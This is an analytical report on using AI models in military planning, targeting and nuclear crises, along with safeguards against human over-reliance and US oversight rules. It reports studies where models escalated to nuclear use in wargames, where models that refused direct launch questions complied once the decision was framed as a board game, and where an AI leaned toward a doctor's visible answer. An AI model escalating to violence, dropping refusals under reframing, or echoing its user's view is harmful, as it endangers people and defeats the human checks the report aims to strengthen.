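The case was the Joint Common Missile, which the Army and Navy wanted for three types of helicopter and a fighter jet. The programme was about six months from the decision to begin full development. The approved requirement was for a seeker that could find targets in three ways, a warhead for several kinds of target, and one motor for all the aircraft. The programme office expected development to take 48 months and each missile to cost $108,000 to $120,000. An independent Pentagon estimate was 72 to 144 months and $153,000 per missile. The case material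 rated the overall technical risk as medium to high.

Respondents could choose to develop the full missile in one step, or in two or three increments, with a simpler version entering service first. They also picked a schedule, a cost, components, aircraft and reasons from fixed lists. The 31 professionals were officers and civilians studying at the school, whose answers came from a survey Robert Mortlock published in 2020. Last gave the same material to two versions each of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, and to two models that anyone can download, Mistral Small 3 and Qwen 2.5. Each model answered 30 times, starting afresh each time.

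| | 31 professionals | 240 AI runs |
|---|---|---|
| Single step | 22.6% | 96.3% |
| Two increments | 41.9% | 3.8% |
| Three increments | 35.5% | 0% |
| Chose the programme office's schedule | 42% or 57% | 91% |
| Chose the programme office's cost | 55% or 57% | 92% |
| Variety of strategies, as a share of the maximum | 97% | 15% |

(The study gives two figures for the professionals' choices of schedule and cost.)

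Seven of the eight models chose the single step in all 30 runs, always with the programme office's schedule and cost. The study calls this anchoring, staying too close to the first figures one sees. The exception, Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose two increments in nine runs and the 48-month schedule in only nine. The ChatGPT and Gemini versions that reason at length before answering made the same choices as the quicker versions.

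The models rarely selected reasons that referred to the independent estimate. They rated almost every source of information significantly important, but usually rated the risk assessment only moderately important.

Last reports optimism bias in 96 per cent of the AI runs and 45 per cent of the professionals. The study's definition of optimism bias requires choosing the 48-month schedule, which only 219 AI runs (91 per cent) did, so the AI figure is too high. The human figure must be an estimate, because the definition depends on how each person combined several answers and only group totals were available. The gap is still large, since at most 57 per cent of the professionals chose that schedule. The study also reports higher AI rates on four other measures of bias, but these provide limited extra evidence because three of the five measures require the 48-month schedule, so one choice can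 count as three biases.

The variety figures are Shannon entropy values, *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of respondents who chose each strategy. Entropy is zero when everyone makes the same choice and 1.58 when three strategies are equally popular. The professionals scored 1.54 and the AI runs 0.23. Last values the professionals' variety because it included many plans that reduced risk. However, people choosing at random would also score close to the maximum. Among the professionals who chose increments, 71 per cent postponed the seeker and 63 per cent the warhead, although the warhead was the riskier component. Mortlock's survey had already raised the possibility that bias caused some of the spread.

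### Testing the inference

The services approved the single-step plan in 2004 and cancelled the missile six months later. Its successor went ahead in 2015 in increments, starting with a missile that had a simpler seeker and an existing warhead and motor, for only two types of helicopter. According to Last, the AI models repeated the original mistake, while most of the professionals avoided it.

This criticism relies partly on hindsight. The cancellation does not prove that an incremental plan would have succeeded in 2004. None of the 31 professionals proposed the plan that the services later adopted, and they matched it only in preferring increments. A better criticism of the models is that they disregarded the independent estimate and the risk rating, which were both in the material they received.

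The professionals had also discussed the benefits of incremental development in class before the survey, which was help the models did not have. This could explain much of the gap, and a fairer test would give the lesson to both groups or to neither.

The order of the material may have mattered too. The study kept it the same in every run, with the single step labelled Strategy A and the programme office's figures ahead of the independent ones. Language models can favour an option because of its position in a list, so *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) shuffled the options in every run. Without a shuffled version of the missile case, it is hard to distinguish anchoring from a tendency to pick the first answer.

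The study's significance tests treat each of the 240 runs as a separate respondent, but asking one model 30 times only shows how consistent it is, much like asking one officer the same question 30 times. A stricter test would count each of the five companies behind the models as one adviser, in which case all five preferred the single step, compared with seven of the 31 professionals. If the two groups did not really differ, the models would favour the single step this strongly about 0.2 per cent of the time. The difference is therefore probably real for this case and these respondents. More runs could not show whether it would also appear with a ship, a software programme or another missile.

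Last suggests that the models followed the majority of the documents. The requirement, the budget and the draft schedule all supported the programme office, and only the independent estimate clearly contradicted it. This explanation is plausible but untested. One test would be to add a sentence saying that the law requires an independent estimate because programme offices tend to be optimistic. If that changed the models' choices, the fault would be much easier to correct than the same bias in people.

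### Language models in simulated crises

In a 2024 study, Rivera and colleagues put five language models, all now long out of date, in charge of fictional countries. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all five tended to escalate and that most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played 21 games against one another and against copies of themselves, over 329 turns. Each model led one of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Every turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the other's move, and chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's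 capital and population centres. At the nuclear levels, a random accident could escalate an action by one to three steps.

| Share of each model's games in which it reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Strategic nuclear threats | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games and made strategic threats in 76 per cent. There were three all-out attacks, but in two of them GPT-5.2 had chosen a lesser action and the accident rule escalated it. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the other side. After one side took a nuclear step, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

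GPT-5.2's behaviour differed most between games with and without a deadline. It reached the tactical nuclear level in 17 per cent of games without one and in all games with one. Payne concludes that a model that seems restrained in one situation may be aggressive in another. The two sets of games also used different scenarios, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario.

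The 95 per cent figure needs careful interpretation for two reasons. It appears to count every action at or above the level of a limited nuclear strike, and the list ranks threats against cities above that level, so some of these games may have involved only a threat. Each game also offers many chances to escalate, with an average of about 16 turns, or 31 choices for the two sides together. If each choice had an independent one-in-ten chance of being nuclear use, 96 per cent of games would include it.

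### From a game to a question from staff

The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a side with enough territory won the game. Military losses weakened a side, but civilian deaths did not count towards victory or defeat. One scenario included a warning that backing down would make allies defect, and another included a warning that failing to strike first meant "certain destruction". A model may escalate under these conditions simply because escalation helps it win.

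Payne points out that the three models behaved very differently with the same briefings, so the briefings did not fully determine their behaviour. This is good evidence that the choice of model matters, but much weaker evidence that any of these models would advise a real government to use nuclear weapons. The study also had no human players, so it does not show that people would have been more restrained under the same rules.

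Models may refuse a direct question but go along with the same decision when it is framed as a game. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch. When the researchers turned the decision into a board game in which launching was always the best move, all nine models played. A refusal is therefore a poor safeguard, since a staff officer could describe a real problem as an exercise.

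Jensen and colleagues came closer to staff work by asking models to recommend a course of action. They wrote 151 scenarios with real countries as the decision-makers and collected about 380,000 answers from eight models. Refusals were rare. In crises, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Most of these answers recommended threats rather than use. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, at 1.9 per cent, but it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation, at 58 per cent.

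By comparison, at least 268 of roughly 650 choices in Payne's games, about two in five, were nuclear steps, apparently including warnings and displays of force. The two studies used different scenarios and mostly different models, although both included GPT-5.2. Even so, the contrast suggests that models choose nuclear action more often in games than they would recommend it when advising staff.

The recommendations were unstable, however. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same question five times, all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts. Three models recommended nuclear options more often when the prompt said the state's survival was at stake and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, which could be a bias or a reasonable judgement about that country's position.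 A staff officer who describes a crisis dramatically may therefore get a more aggressive plan, and one who dislikes an answer can keep asking until they get one they prefer.

Answering multiple-choice questions is still quite different from giving real advice, because a military staff would also ask follow-up questions, add intelligence and propose options that are not on the list. Neither study measured what a commander would do after reading the model's answer.

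### When many offices ask the same model

In a ministry, several offices may put the same question to the same model. Suppose a programme office, a cost assessment office and the staff of a funding board each ask whether a missile can be ready in 48 months. If all three report that it can, the board may mistake one model's answer for three independent opinions.

Agreement among three advisers can be much stronger evidence when they judge independently than when they all pass on one model's answer. Suppose the board must choose between two plans that seem equally likely to be right, and each adviser picks the right one 80 per cent of the time. One adviser's recommendation raises the chance that a plan is right from 50 to 80 per cent. If three independent advisers recommend the same plan, the odds that it is right are 64 to 1, or a chance of about 98 per cent. If three offices pass on the answer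 of a single model that is also right 80 per cent of the time, the chance is still 80 per cent.

Different models can make the same mistakes too. A rough formula for the number of independent advisers that *n* models are worth is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

where *r* is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. With a correlation of 0.5, eight models are worth fewer than two independent advisers.

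In the missile study, seven models from five companies in three countries made the same choice every time, which is a reason to worry that different models share the same errors. However, a single case cannot show how closely their errors are related in general, and models may also agree because they are right. The evidence from Jensen and colleagues varies by subject. Of the 28 pairs of models, 27 gave measurably different answers on escalation. None did on whether a country should seek nuclear weapons, although that subject had only a third as many scenarios in which to detect a difference. A second model may therefore provide a real second opinion on some questions and add almost nothing on others.

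Shared errors would do the most damage where the ministry has set up a separate check. The independent cost estimate exists because programme offices have long been too optimistic about costs. If the independent estimators relied on the same model as the programme office, their figure could repeat the same errors while still appearing independent.

People's preferences can make this worse. Last cites a 2023 study by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, who found that officials were more likely to follow algorithmic advice when it matched what they already believed, and did not defer to algorithms blindly. If a model recommends a single-step plan, programme managers who already want one may welcome the advice while those who prefer increments ignore it, so the board would hear about the model mainly from people who agreed with it.

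### Where AI could help planners

A language model can draft a plan in minutes, so staff can ask for several. In the missile case, planners could have requested one plan for each level of acceptable risk, with the cost, schedule and postponed components of each. This would have left the choice to the planners. They would still have had to check that the plans differed in substance, because the models showed little variety on their own.

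Last recommends using AI to build a structured baseline, a standard analysis that people can compare with their own judgement. It would list where the programme office and the independent estimators disagree, and show how the result changes with each assumption. For the missile, it would have put 48 months beside 72 to 144 months and prompted officials to explain the difference. Officials who departed from the baseline could record their reasons so that later reviewers could learn from them.

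Claude Sonnet 4.6's results are somewhat encouraging. It averaged 11.5 on the study's 15-point scale for planning quality, compared with an estimated 10.3 for the professionals and 7.3 for the other seven models. Its nine incremental plans scored highest of all. But one person did the scoring, and the scale gives points for using the independent estimate and the risk ratings, so it measures how respondents handled the evidence more than whether their plans would have worked.

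Staff can also use models to challenge their assumptions. Last proposes having one model write a plan and using another to attack it with independent estimates and examples of past failures. Last also cites 2024 research by the RAND Corporation, which found that an AI application could reveal gaps in the Army's preparation of intelligence. Advice like this is fairly safe to use because staff can check each gap themselves.

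A model's warnings may be more useful than its predictions. In one of Payne's games, Gemini's analysis included a warning that GPT-5.2's habit of making empty threats might hide preparations for a real nuclear attack. Gemini then predicted only another threat, but GPT-5.2 attacked that turn. Staff reading the same analysis could have prepared for an attack and disregarded the forecast.

Simulated crises may be useful to planners because models can play thousands of games, far more than a staff could, and some may reveal a path to war that nobody had considered. Payne argues that the simulations must be calibrated against what is known about human reasoning. Without that calibration, the number of games that end in nuclear war is a poor guide to how likely a real one is.

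The missile study compared people against AI, but ministries mostly want to know whether people plan better with AI than without it. Last proposes an experiment in which professionals receive an AI analysis along with the case. The experiment would be more informative if some of the analyses contained deliberate errors, such as a missing independent estimate.

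## Reducing over-reliance in commands and staffs

Telling people to be careful with AI advice does little to stop them from following it when it is wrong. The safeguards with better evidence change what people practise, what they see first or how much time they have. Most of that evidence comes from doctors and students, since few researchers have tested safeguards on military staffs.

### An invented workload: 300 recommendations in a shift

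In this invented example, a headquarters receives 300 AI recommendations in a 12-hour shift for strikes, vehicles to watch or changes to patrol routes. The three people who review them have 2,160 minutes between them, or at most 7.2 minutes per recommendation. If each reviewer loses two hours to meals, handovers and telephone calls, that falls to six minutes.

Suppose the commander then requires a 20-minute check, long enough to find a recent image and compare the sources. Checking all 300 recommendations would take 100 hours, so the headquarters would need nine reviewers per shift instead of three. Three reviewers could check only 108 of them.

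| Arrangement | Reviewers | Recommendations per shift | Minutes for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum check | 3 | 300 | 7.2 |
| 20-minute check, more staff | 9 | 300 | 20 |
| 20-minute check, slower pace | 3 | 108 | 20 |
| 20-minute check for 60 strikes only | 3 | 300 | 20 for strikes, 4 for the rest |

The slower pace amounts to a limit of nine decisions an hour. The evidence for such a limit is indirect. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that pathologists gave more weight to an AI's estimate under time pressure. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch errors when a system is usually reliable and they are handling several tasks near the end of a shift. Neither source tested a limit, however, and a limit can fail if reviewers treat the 20 minutes as a waiting period.

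### Training and practice with wrong advice

General lessons about AI seem to offer little protection against over-reliance. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI course, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three cases. These doctors scored 14 percentage points lower than the others after statistical adjustment. If their scores on the other three cases did not suffer, they lost about 28 points on the cases with errors. The trial included no untrained doctors, so the course may still have helped somewhat.

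Experience alone does not prevent over-reliance either. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of the most experienced readers fell from 82 to 46 per cent, and that of the least experienced from 80 to 20 per cent. A review of older research, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals and that training and instructions cannot prevent it.

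Training on one system's known errors, which the Patriot crews of 2003 lacked, is more specific. Analysts who use the launcher software could learn which lorries it mistakes for launchers, and in what terrain. CSET recommends that operators involved in lethal operations pass an examination for their role. A two-hour lesson on current faults would be much shorter than a 20-hour course, but users would need another lesson whenever an update changed the faults.

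There is better evidence for practice with wrong advice. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had 88 engineering students run a simulated spacecraft's life-support system with a program that diagnosed faults. The researchers told all the students that the program was imperfect and that they should always check it. Half the students then received a wrong diagnosis early in the session. When the program gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, two of these 44 students followed it, compared with nine of the 44 who had seen only correct ones. Among the students who used the program longest, those who had seen the early error checked more of the relevant information and did not take significantly more time.

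The benefit may not carry over to other kinds of error. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey ran a similar experiment with 24 students, described in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, and let some of them experience missed alarms during training. Of this group, 18 per cent overlooked the next fault that the program missed, compared with 80 per cent of those who had only received a warning. But about three-quarters of all participants later accepted a wrong diagnosis, regardless of their training. A military exercise therefore needs to include missed launchers, false ones and some old sightings that look current.

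Such exercises can also teach too much distrust. In Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment, trust fell sharply after the early error and never reached the other group's level, even after many correct diagnoses. Because a good system makes few errors, an exercise has to include more than staff would normally see. Instructors should therefore tell staff the real error rate afterwards.

### What reviewers see, and when

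A headquarters can require reviewers to record their own judgement before the software displays its answer. They then have to look at the evidence, and their answers show how well they do without help. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared this sequence with the reverse in a trial with 70 doctors. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85 per cent and those who gave their own first scored 82 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial was a weak test of whether judging first protects against bad advice, because the AI alone scored close to 90 per cent and left few errors to catch.

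Doctors who gave their own opinion first took 57 seconds longer per case on average, or 92 seconds when the researchers excluded participants who had not followed the instructions. For 300 recommendations, the extra time would take up 13 to 21 per cent of the three reviewers' time. The transcripts also suggested that the AI leaned towards the doctor's answer when it could see it, although it was instructed to analyse the case independently. Reviewers' first answers should therefore stay out of the model's input.

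Asking for a human judgement first is a form of "cognitive forcing", which deliberately interrupts quick acceptance. In research cited by *AI Watchdog* (2026), forcing methods reduced automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations did, but three of them failed in an experiment on psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often find the most effective methods frustrating. A tired reviewer may enter any answer just to unlock the screen.

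People may also become attached to a wrong first answer, though *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) treats this as an open question. In a quiz studied in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams were especially likely to miss correct advice when one AI agreed with their wrong answer.

Some designs save time by requiring independent work only when the software flags a doubtful case, which depends on the flag being accurate. In a mathematical model in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026), a flag caught 60 per cent of the AI's blind spots but also marked 40 per cent of the cases the AI handled well. Using that flag was worse than using the better of two fixed routines without one.

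One trial of confidence displays was encouraging. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained doctors ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which contained planted errors. Some doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a score and traffic light based on ratings by three different language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). A traffic light takes seconds to read, but it could show green for a wrong answer if the rating models make the same mistake as ChatGPT. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* cites a study in which showing clinicians the AI's certainty improved their performance overall, but they did worse when the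 AI was highly certain.

None of these trials tested displaying the age of the data. The case for doing so is still strong, because it is cheap and Minab showed how long an outdated entry can go uncorrected. The display would fail if it showed the date an entry was last edited instead of the date of the last image.

The wording of advice matters too. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* describes an experiment in which 954 people decided whether to send police or medical help to someone in a mental health crisis. A biased AI's recommendations biased their decisions, but neutrally worded flags did not. A flag such as "resembles a launcher, last seen three hours ago" may therefore be safer than a recommendation to "strike". But people may also make less use of a flag when it is right.

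### Explanations

Explanations can increase misplaced trust, although officials often expect them to reduce over-reliance. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites evidence that people treat an explanation as a general sign of competence instead of judging its content. In a study of brain imaging, detailed and fluent reasons from GPT-4 led people to defer to it even when it was wrong. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), users welcomed and looked at the explanations but accepted the advice no more or less often.

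Other results are more favourable to explanations. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that they raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent without measurably reducing how often people overrode wrong advice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that explanations raised confidence but not accuracy in one task, but helped people recover from the AI's errors in another, which was based on a law school admission test.

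The difference probably arises because some explanations make the answer easier to check than others. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task unaided. Two dated images of a building, shown side by side, would make checking that easy, whereas a reviewer given a fluent paragraph about why the building is probably a depot would still have to find the images. If each explanation took a minute to read, 300 of them would take five of the shift's 36 reviewer-hours.

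### An independent second check

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If not, a second person decides, also without seeing the AI's advice. In simulations using more than 41,000 human judgements from existing studies, this method was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice.

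If both people have accuracy *p*, the system has accuracy *s* and all errors are independent, the accuracy of this method is

*ps* + *p*²(1 − *s*) + *p*(1 − *p*)*s*

In the earlier example, where an analyst is right 80 per cent of the time and a system is right 90 per cent of the time, this gives 92.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 87.6 per cent for the analyst who received advice directly. The improvement depends on the first analyst and the system making errors independently. If both are wrong on the same 8 per cent of cases, accuracy falls to 89.2 per cent, slightly below that of the system alone.

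The method also has a serious weakness for targeting. It gains accuracy by using more of the AI's correct answers, but the method did 11.9 points worse than ordinary advice when the AI was wrong. Nobody looks again if the first person makes the same mistake as the AI. For strikes, a headquarters could instead have a second person check every case without seeing the first result, and hold the strike if either person objects. At 60 strikes per shift and 20 minutes per check, this would take another 20 hours of work each shift, or nearly two more reviewers.

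Even the original method needs extra staff time. A second person had to decide in 20 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the task. In the workload example, the average time per judgement would fall from 7.2 minutes to between 4.8 and 6 minutes.

### Exercises without the system

Several of these safeguards assume that staff can still do the work themselves. *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* gives the example of the autopilot, which made flying safer but can also make users complacent and less likely to cross-check information. In *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems*, the modelled value of independent work is 0.85 when people have practised alone and 0.78 when they have mostly followed the AI, compared with 0.80 for the AI itself. Asking people for an independent judgement is therefore worthwhile only in the first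 case. These figures come from the model's assumptions, not from measurements of people.

Ringquist and Thompson (2026), two US Army instructors, worry about a less measurable skill, practical wisdom. In *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, they argue from Aristotle that commanders acquire it by deliberating, so repeatedly deferring to AI could erode it even if the AI makes better decisions. The argument is philosophical and lacks experimental evidence, but it is a reason for commanders as well as analysts to practise without the system.

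A headquarters that ran one shift a month without AI would go without it for about one shift in 60. It would learn how accurate its staff are unaided, and whether they could cope if an enemy cut the network or a supplier withdrew a model. The exercise would be of little use if the staff had used AI to prepare the target list the day before.

### Groupthink and the pressure to act fast

Groupthink, in which people suppress their doubts to keep a group in agreement, can defeat all of these safeguards. It is especially dangerous when a government is deciding whether to go to war. Ministers may never see the software. An analyst uses it, a superior edits the analyst's draft, and ministers read a short assessment that may not show which judgements came from a model, so a traffic light on the analyst's screen does not help them. In 2024 the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, recommended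 offering leaders short expert briefings just before major security decisions that rely on intelligence produced with AI.

Governments tried to organise dissent long before AI. In 1976 outside experts known as Team B challenged the CIA's assessment of Soviet military power, and the CIA eventually revised its estimates. After an inquiry criticised groupthink in Britain's decision to invade Iraq, the British defence ministry wrote a handbook on how to challenge plans. But leaders can use a challenge to get the answer they want. Before the same war, a Pentagon office supplied alternative intelligence on Iraq, and Senator Carl Levin later accused the office of manipulating intelligence to support the administration's policy. Challengers need access to the decision-makers, but their careers should not depend on the people whose plan they criticise.

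Incentives can be as powerful as group loyalty. In Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026), a former senior military official says that after about two weeks of any conflict, forces run through their prepared targets and commanders start demanding more. An article in the US Army War College's War Room (2026) warns that people who cannot keep up with AI may conceal failures. To counter both problems, a headquarters could report how many planted errors its reviewers caught and how much good advice they rejected, as well as how many targets they approved. It needs the figure for rejected good advice because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error.

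Reviewers also need to see some of the options the software left out. Talbert (2026), in *The Triage Trap*, argues that AI can determine which options reach a commander before any human judgement begins. If the software presents 300 recommendations, checking them carefully would not reveal a better option ranked 301st, but checking a small random sample of the rejected options might.

### Who can object, and who can suspend the system

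Someone who doubts a recommendation needs to be able to pause it and check. In the invented headquarters, any reviewer could put a recommendation on hold without asking permission, and the commander could overrule the hold only by giving a written reason. This would protect junior staff better than a general invitation to speak up, because the commander would have to answer the objection. The arrangement fails if reviewers who use holds get worse assessments, so someone outside the chain of command should look at how their careers progress.

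Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Defense Department to name one accountable person for each engagement that involves AI targeting, and to require careful human review of each AI-generated target at every stage. Accountability should make people more careful, but only if they have time. If several stages have to share 7.2 minutes, the named person may simply be the one who gets the blame. (Legal duties to verify targets apply as well.)

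CSET proposes that units appoint a responsible AI officer to record incidents and report them to a higher authority. It also wants commanders to decide when and where staff may use a system, and units to renew their certification regularly. Suspending a system should be easier than restarting it. For example, a shift leader could switch off the launcher detector in forests after two serious errors, but only the commander could restore it, after a test. The 18th Airborne Corps has shown that operators can switch off an algorithm that is losing accuracy. Suspension also has drawbacks, and a staff that has never practised without the system will be reluctant to suspend it.

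### When delay costs lives

The main objection to these safeguards is that a slower force may lose more of its own people, or let an enemy kill civilians. This is sometimes true. A 20-minute check is useless against a missile that arrives in two. A check is worth the delay if

*rH* > *eL*

where *r* is how much the check reduces the chance of a wrong strike, *H* is the number of people a wrong strike would kill, *e* is the chance of losing the target during the check, and *L* is the number of people it would then kill.

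Suppose a 20-minute check cuts the chance of a wrong strike from 5 to 2 per cent, a wrong strike kills ten people, and a launcher that gets away kills one person on average. If launchers stay in place for two hours and the staff spot them at random moments, about one in six will leave during the check. These figures are all invented, and the formula counts every life equally.

| Target | Chance of losing it | Lives saved by checking | Lives lost to delay |
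|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed building | 0% | 0.30 | 0 |
| Parked launcher | 17% | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Launcher preparing to fire | 80% | 0.30 | 0.80 |

The check is clearly worthwhile for the building and probably for the parked launcher, but not for the launcher that is about to fire. If reviewers did the check superficially and cut the risk by only one percentage point, it would save 0.10 lives. If it were still slow, it would be worse than no check for the parked launcher too.

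When a crew has only a minute to decide, most safeguards have to be in place beforehand. The crew can practise handling wrong advice, learn the system's faults and choose a cautious default label for unidentified aircraft. Decisions about fixed targets and weapons purchases usually leave time for a full check, as do most decisions to start a war, but a response to an attack already under way may not.

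The distinction works only if commanders reserve "urgent" for recommendations they have no time to check. A commander under pressure could mark 250 of the 300 recommendations as urgent and skip the check for all of them. The headquarters should record the reason for each urgent marking and later compare it with what happened. If most of the targets marked urgent were buildings that had stood in the same place for years, the commander had time to check them.

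## Governance and oversight of military AI in the United States

Many American officials can approve, suspend, inspect or refuse to fund a decision-support system, but it is often unclear which of them has to act when its advice gets worse. The Defense Department's best-known policy on autonomy covers weapons but not software that only advises people. The main orders on military AI from 2026 are mostly meant to speed up adoption, although they also call for common tests and training.

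### Who can approve, stop, inspect and fund

| Who | What they can do | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Defence secretary and deputy | Set policy, and order units to adopt a system or stop using it | Congress has to provide the money |
| Super Intelligence Office | Run the Maven programme and agree with AI companies how often they deliver new models | Another office authorises Maven to run on military networks |
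| Military services | Approve requirements, run tests and train users | Each sets its own standard of evidence |
| Commanders | Decide how their staff use a system | They depend on others for test results |
| Military lawyers | Advise on proposed targets and new weapons | The commander makes the decision |
| Operational test office | Approve test plans for major programmes and judge whether the tests were adequate | It has about half the civilian posts it had in early 2025 |
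| Inspector general | Audit and investigate the department from within | Can recommend changes but not order them |
| Congress | Pass laws, and provide or withhold money | Relies heavily on the department for information |
| GAO | Audit programmes for Congress | Can recommend changes but not order them |

Responsibility for Maven alone is split among the Super Intelligence Office, the Army and the undersecretary for research and engineering. If an update made the launcher detector mistake more lorries for launchers, one unit might notice and switch it off while the others went on using it. The programme manager is supposed to set the triggers for new tests, but this works only if units know who that is and report what they see.

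The department has been slow to set out in writing who does what in its AI work, while Maven has spread across the military. In March 2022 GAO recommended that it finish its guidance on the roles of the services and other offices. The department agreed, and it has since carried out the audit's other six recommendations. It issued a charter for the central AI office in November 2024 but not the directive on roles that was supposed to follow. In August 2025 it reorganised the office, so the charter needed rewriting too. A year later, officials estimated that they would finish both documents by April 2027, five years after the recommendation.

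### The Super Intelligence Office

In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence" in official correspondence, websites, reports and job titles. The Chief Digital and AI Office then became the Super Intelligence Office. The name does not mark a technical advance, and the order leaves existing rules on AI unchanged, as Vincent reported in November. Cameron Stanley, who runs the office, called the name "a clear signal of where the Department of War is going" and said the office's programmes and partnerships would continue uninterrupted.

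The office also redesigned its website and removed basic details of its priorities and structure. By 24 November the leadership page listed only Stanley and his deputy, Andy Mapes. An anonymous source told Vincent that Colonel Molly Solsbury, whose appointment had been reported less than four months earlier, was no longer Maven's programme director, and that several other senior posts seemed to be empty. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who was running Maven.

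Savan Kong, a former chief experience officer at the department, accepted that new teams reorganise, but said that "who runs a program like Maven isn't a minor detail". A former military official warned that without transparency there was a real risk of people misusing AI. The missing names make it harder for a company, a journalist or a unit with a faulty detector to find the person responsible, although Congress can still ask for them and their absence is not evidence of misuse.

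### Directive 3000.09 and the software it leaves out

The US Department of Defense first issued its directive on autonomous weapons in 2012. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January. Its central rule requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also review some autonomous weapons. Breaking Defense noted that the deputy secretary can waive most of that review "in cases of urgent military need", and a provision called *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* requires the defence secretary to notify Congress of waivers.

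Outsiders cannot easily tell how well the review works. A 2019 Congressional Research Service report, cited by Lawfare, found that no weapon was known to have gone through it. Four years later, officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that the directive has a serious gap because it does not cover software that analyses intelligence, proposes targets or ranks courses of action. In their view, policymakers have neglected such systems because a person still makes the final decision, even though the software has already narrowed the choices. They want the department to extend the directive to decision support and add their proposed rules on accountability, human review and records.

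The directive does not cover a platform like Maven, but the boundary is odd. A weapon still counts as semi-autonomous if its own software finds possible targets, points them out and ranks them, as long as the operator chooses which to attack. The directive's testing rules therefore apply to a detector built into a missile battery. If the same detector ran in Maven and sent its results to the battery over a network, the rules would cover the battery but not the detector.

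CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would remove this boundary by treating the software that links sensors to weapons as a weapon system. That would cover Maven's targeting functions, but it could also cover a lot of harmless software, since Maven is also meant to handle supply and budget data. A narrower rule could cover only outputs that staff use to choose or rank targets. A fuel forecast would then be exempt unless staff used it to choose which enemy depot to bomb.

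### What the law already requires

The law of armed conflict applies to every strike, whether the target was identified with Maven or by other means. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians and take feasible precautions to verify what they are attacking. They must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that the directive requires people who authorise or operate the weapons it covers to follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. American targeting procedures also require review by military lawyers and approval by a commander.

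The department relies on these duties to defend its use of AI. In the NOTUS article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an official said that responsibility for lawful use rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself", and that under the directive a human operator has always been "in the loop". The second claim is hard to reconcile with the directive, which defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention.

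Existing law is better suited to judging individual decisions than to finding a fault that affects many of them. Suppose 20 commanders each approve 50 targets from a ranked list and, unknown to them, 3 per cent of the entries are out of date. About 30 of the 1,000 strikes will hit the wrong place. Commanders are judged under the law on the information reasonably available to them at the time, so they may all have acted lawfully. Testing the list beforehand might have revealed the fault, but the law of armed conflict does not specify who should have done this or what error rate is acceptable.

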